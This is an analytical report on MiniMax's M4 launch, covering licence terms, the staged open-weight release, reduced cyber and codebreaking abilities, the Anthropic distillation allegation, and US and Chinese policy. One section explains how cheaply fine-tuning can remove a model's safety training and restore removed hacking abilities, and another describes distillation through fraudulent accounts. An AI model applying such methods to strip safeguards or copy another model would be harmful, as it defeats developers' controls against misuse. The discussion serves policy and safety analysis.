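MiniMax followed the 2025 trend with M1 but departed from it with M2.7, three months before Moonshot introduced its own restriction on hosts. Restrictions from two companies do not yet amount to an industry trend, especially while Zhipu releases its flagship under the MIT license.

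Moonshot's version also targets the problem better. It counts a host's whole revenue, so it covers a large cloud company even if sales from one model are small, and it exempts companies that use K3 internally. M3's licence has no such exemption. A software company with $50 million in sales could use K3 to write its code without permission, but would probably need MiniMax's written permission to do the same with M3.

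## The dispute over releasing capable models to everyone

People arguing over the licences mostly assumed that MiniMax would publish its weights. With M4, the company has made publication depend on safety tests.

### M4's launch conditions

In July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information about MiniMax's original plan. The company aimed to open-source a model of M4's size, then known internally as M3 Pro, perhaps as early as the third quarter. M4 went on sale two months after that quarter ended, but MiniMax did not release the weights with it.

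According to TrustList, a software directory that checked MiniMax's launch page, MiniMax will release M4's weights only after it and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, which it hopes will take no more than a few weeks. TrustList also reports that MiniMax has reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. Dr. Web's *MiniMax M4: Fähigkeiten für Cyberangriffe gedrosselt* (2026) likewise reports the weakened attack abilities and the later release of the weights. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reports that MiniMax made the cuts because M4 had shown dangerous abilities in testing.

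MiniMax already markets M4 as a leading open-source model, but IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it as closed for now.

### The cryptography research

Two weeks before the launch, on 20 November, MiniMax published research in which an AI model searched for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The model found flaws in experimental designs and in old entries to standards competitions, and solved previously unsolved public challenge problems. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that the work does not establish attacks on mainstream standards such as AES, RSA or SHA-256.

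Reports disagree about which model did this. MiniMax's post describes an internal-only research model called MIM, and Yicai and TechNode also attribute the work to an internal model. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) treats MIM and M4 as separate, and says that qualified researchers can request access to MIM by email. But AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article of 7 December, says MiniMax's head of AI safety credited "an M4 model". Both accounts could be true if MIM is an unrestricted or experimental version of M4. Until MiniMax explains how the two models are related, it is safer to attribute the work to MIM.

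If MIM is unrelated to M4, MiniMax can publish M4's weights and keep its best codebreaking model private. If they are versions of the same model, the published weights might contain much of the same codebreaking ability. That would be consistent with AIAIAI.FYI's summary, which gives worries about encryption as the reason for the delay.

### Open, restricted and staged release

Supporters of open release worry about who controls a model. When only the maker has the weights, the maker and any government that can give it orders decide who may use them. The US government has already restricted one frontier model, and 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to The Next Web. They expected attackers to get capable models anyway.

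Nobody can take an open model away from a hospital that has installed it, and the hospital doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Researchers can test the model without asking permission, examine its internal workings, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Yan's belief that no single company or country should own AGI is a moral argument for open models.

Tang Jie of Zhipu wants frontier AI to be open to all. In an article about Tang, The Next Web describes a security argument, borrowed from open-source software, that many independent people find flaws faster than a small team does. It adds that Zhipu benefits commercially from openness, which doesn't make Tang wrong. But flaws in released weights are harder to fix than flaws in software. Someone who finds a bug in an open-source program can often write a fix for users to install, while someone who finds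 a dangerous ability in a set of weights can warn people but cannot remove it from the copies they already have.

Supporters of restriction argue that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A company that sells only API access can correct a safeguard that turns out to be weak, but people running their own copies can train the safeguards away, and a licence won't stop a criminal. Supporters therefore think the benefits of openness can wait, because a company can always publish the weights later.

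In a staged release, the company first offers the model through its API, learns what people can do with it, gives defenders early access, and publishes the weights if the results are good enough. Most of the benefits of openness arrive a little later, and the company can still decide not to publish. MiniMax plans to release M4 this way. But a staged release protects people only if the company would refuse to publish after a bad result, and MiniMax has a strong commercial interest in a good one because it promised at launch to publish the weights.

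### How much risk one more open model adds

Criminals already use open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

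Both sides can cite this evidence. Open models clearly help attackers, but so does stolen or resold access to models on a company's own servers, so keeping weights private would not have stopped all of these attacks. If ordinary precautions prevent nearly all of them, better security may do more good than releasing fewer open models, at least until the attacks become more sophisticated.

How much M4's release would add depends on what people can already download. M4 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and far above M3's 19. Moonshot had planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If it kept to that plan, M4 would not give people who can run models of this size much more general capability than they already have. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布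 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reports that M4 still trails the best foreign closed models, so some defenders have access to stronger models.

The comparison with Kimi offers limited reassurance, because a general index does not measure hacking ability and Moonshot deliberately removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to an attacker. Even among coding tests, the leader varies, with K3.1 Pro ahead by 68% to 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and M4 ahead by 33% to 25% on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which tests work on whole code repositories.

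Price also matters. Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its index cost $1.74 with M4 and $3.68 with K3.1 Pro. Attackers who try thousands of targets might care more about that difference than about a few extra points of ability. These costs are based on API prices, though, and an attacker with a private copy would have to pay for a lot of hardware instead.

Judging each release by how little it adds also overlooks the cumulative effect. If every company may publish a model slightly better than the last open one, open models can reach any level of ability without any single release looking reckless. Moonshot has offered a partial limit, saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit rises as American laboratories improve theirs, and Moonshot could publish next year a model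 that looks too dangerous today.

M4 probably adds only a modest risk from common kinds of attack. The added risk is much harder to judge for difficult work, such as finding new flaws in software or cryptography, where the abilities MiniMax removed would matter most.

### Whether reduced abilities stay reduced

Users can't easily restore M4's reduced abilities through the API, but anyone with enough computing power can train published weights further to try to restore them.

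How easily users can undo a developer's safeguards depends on how the developer built them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the weakest method. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that less than $200 of fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate of an open model from Meta to about 1% on two tests of harmful requests. This was possible because the safety training had suppressed harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

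O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that material, far more than models with safeguards added after training could. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

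Moonshot's method is closer to the second. The company removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Tencent has also removed hacking ability from its open model Hy4 while keeping defensive skills, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026).

Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than dangerous biology knowledge, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program, run it and fix its bugs already has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Someone can restore the rest by training the model on public descriptions of past attacks. Codebreaking would be even harder to remove, since MiniMax describes it as a test of mathematical reasoning and coding, and customers pay for both.

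The Cyber edition raises another doubt, about how MiniMax made the public version of M4. If it trained a fully capable model and then suppressed some of its abilities, much of the original knowledge probably remains in the weights. If it trained the public version without the relevant data, as Moonshot describes, the weights would contain less of that knowledge. An outside evaluator would need to know which method MiniMax used.

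M4's size gives some protection. Training a model takes even more memory than running it, so a $200 experiment on M4 is unlikely. But if even one group succeeded, it could put the altered weights online, and everyone else would need only the hardware to run them. Developers quickly shared altered versions of H3, although H3 is a small fraction of M4's size.

The evaluations should therefore include an attempt to restore the missing abilities. Testing the model as MiniMax ships it would measure the risk from the API, which is already on sale. To measure the risk of publishing the weights, evaluators would have to fine-tune M4 with about as much money and skill as a serious attacker, then compare the result with the Cyber edition.

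### Whether a delay of weeks helps defenders

ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported on launch day that MiniMax planned to open-source M4 in a few weeks. Security researchers could do useful work in that time. With the Cyber edition, approved institutions could search widely used software for the flaws that M4 is good at finding, and report them before attackers have a private copy.

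After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Large technology companies might manage this in weeks. Hospitals, small businesses and factories often take much longer, and some old equipment never gets a fix. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. A Cyber edition reserved for approved institutions would not help those organisations, and they would be the least prepared when the weights came out.

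A delay of a few weeks is more useful for testing than for repairs. If evaluators find that M4 is more dangerous than expected, MiniMax can change the model, wait longer or keep the weights private. But testing helps only if the results can affect MiniMax's decision, and the company said how soon it hoped to finish when nobody outside could yet know the results. If it publishes the weights on schedule whatever the evaluators find, the delay would only give it a few weeks without competition from other hosts.

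MiniMax could make its promise more credible by saying in advance which results would stop the release, and by letting the outside evaluators publish their findings. Supporters of open release should want this too, because the delay temporarily reduces independent scrutiny and published test results would restore part of it.

### Anthropic's distillation allegation

Keeping weights private does not fully contain a model's abilities either, because another company can send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

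Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accused MiniMax in February 2026 of distilling them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it alleged that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and said they were aimed at coding and using software tools. Anthropic argued that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights spreads the danger.

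The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much they improved MiniMax's models. However, the allegation is specific, and if it is true, MiniMax was doing to Anthropic what its own licence for MiniMax-01 prohibited others from doing.

The allegation gives only limited support to the case for restricting capable models. It is a reason to distrust MiniMax, and perhaps to expect its safeguards to be weaker than Claude's. But if a rival can copy useful abilities through an API, keeping the weights private doesn't fully contain those abilities, and a closed model's maker has to monitor its customers as carefully as it protects the weights.

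### Policy in Washington and Beijing

American politicians who oppose Chinese open models often have concerns other than misuse. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen accept that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but they fear dependence and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models.

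Such a ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in important systems. It would not stop criminals from downloading the same files, because federal contracting rules don't apply to them. The recommendation to support American open models also shows that the chairmen object more to Chinese control than to open weights. A company that runs M3 on its own servers is already less dependent on MiniMax than one that buys API access, because MiniMax cannot switch off the company's copy or see its data. The company still depends on MiniMax for better versions and has to trust that training left nothing harmful in the weights.

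Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues for regulating Chinese models instead of banning them. It calls for safety tests for capable models and quotes Anthropic's proposal to test "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". It also quotes an open letter from other AI companies asking for continued access to open models, with "proportionate safeguards". The journal accuses Anthropic of trying to eliminate its open-source competitors indirectly. Testing is a better answer to misuse than a ban on Chinese products, because a dangerous American model would face the same test.

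Just Security points to the International Trade Commission as a remedy for models that infringe American rights, since the commission can exclude infringing goods from the country. That remedy may not work for weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically.

China's government also has reasons for caution, though it publicly supports openness. In July 2026 its leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (Webster, 2026). The same month, Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies release weights. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*,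 Chinese laboratories will probably produce both open and closed models as they approach abilities that American laboratories have judged too dangerous for general release.

The ministry's draft controls on 23 AI technologies, published on 16 October, fit that forecast. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews.com. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

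The models that MiniMax has already opened should therefore be exempt from the new rules. M4's weights are not yet public, so the exemption might not cover them. If officials decided that M4's ability to find vulnerabilities put it on the list, MiniMax might have to register the release before publishing. The reduced public version would be much easier to register than the Cyber edition.
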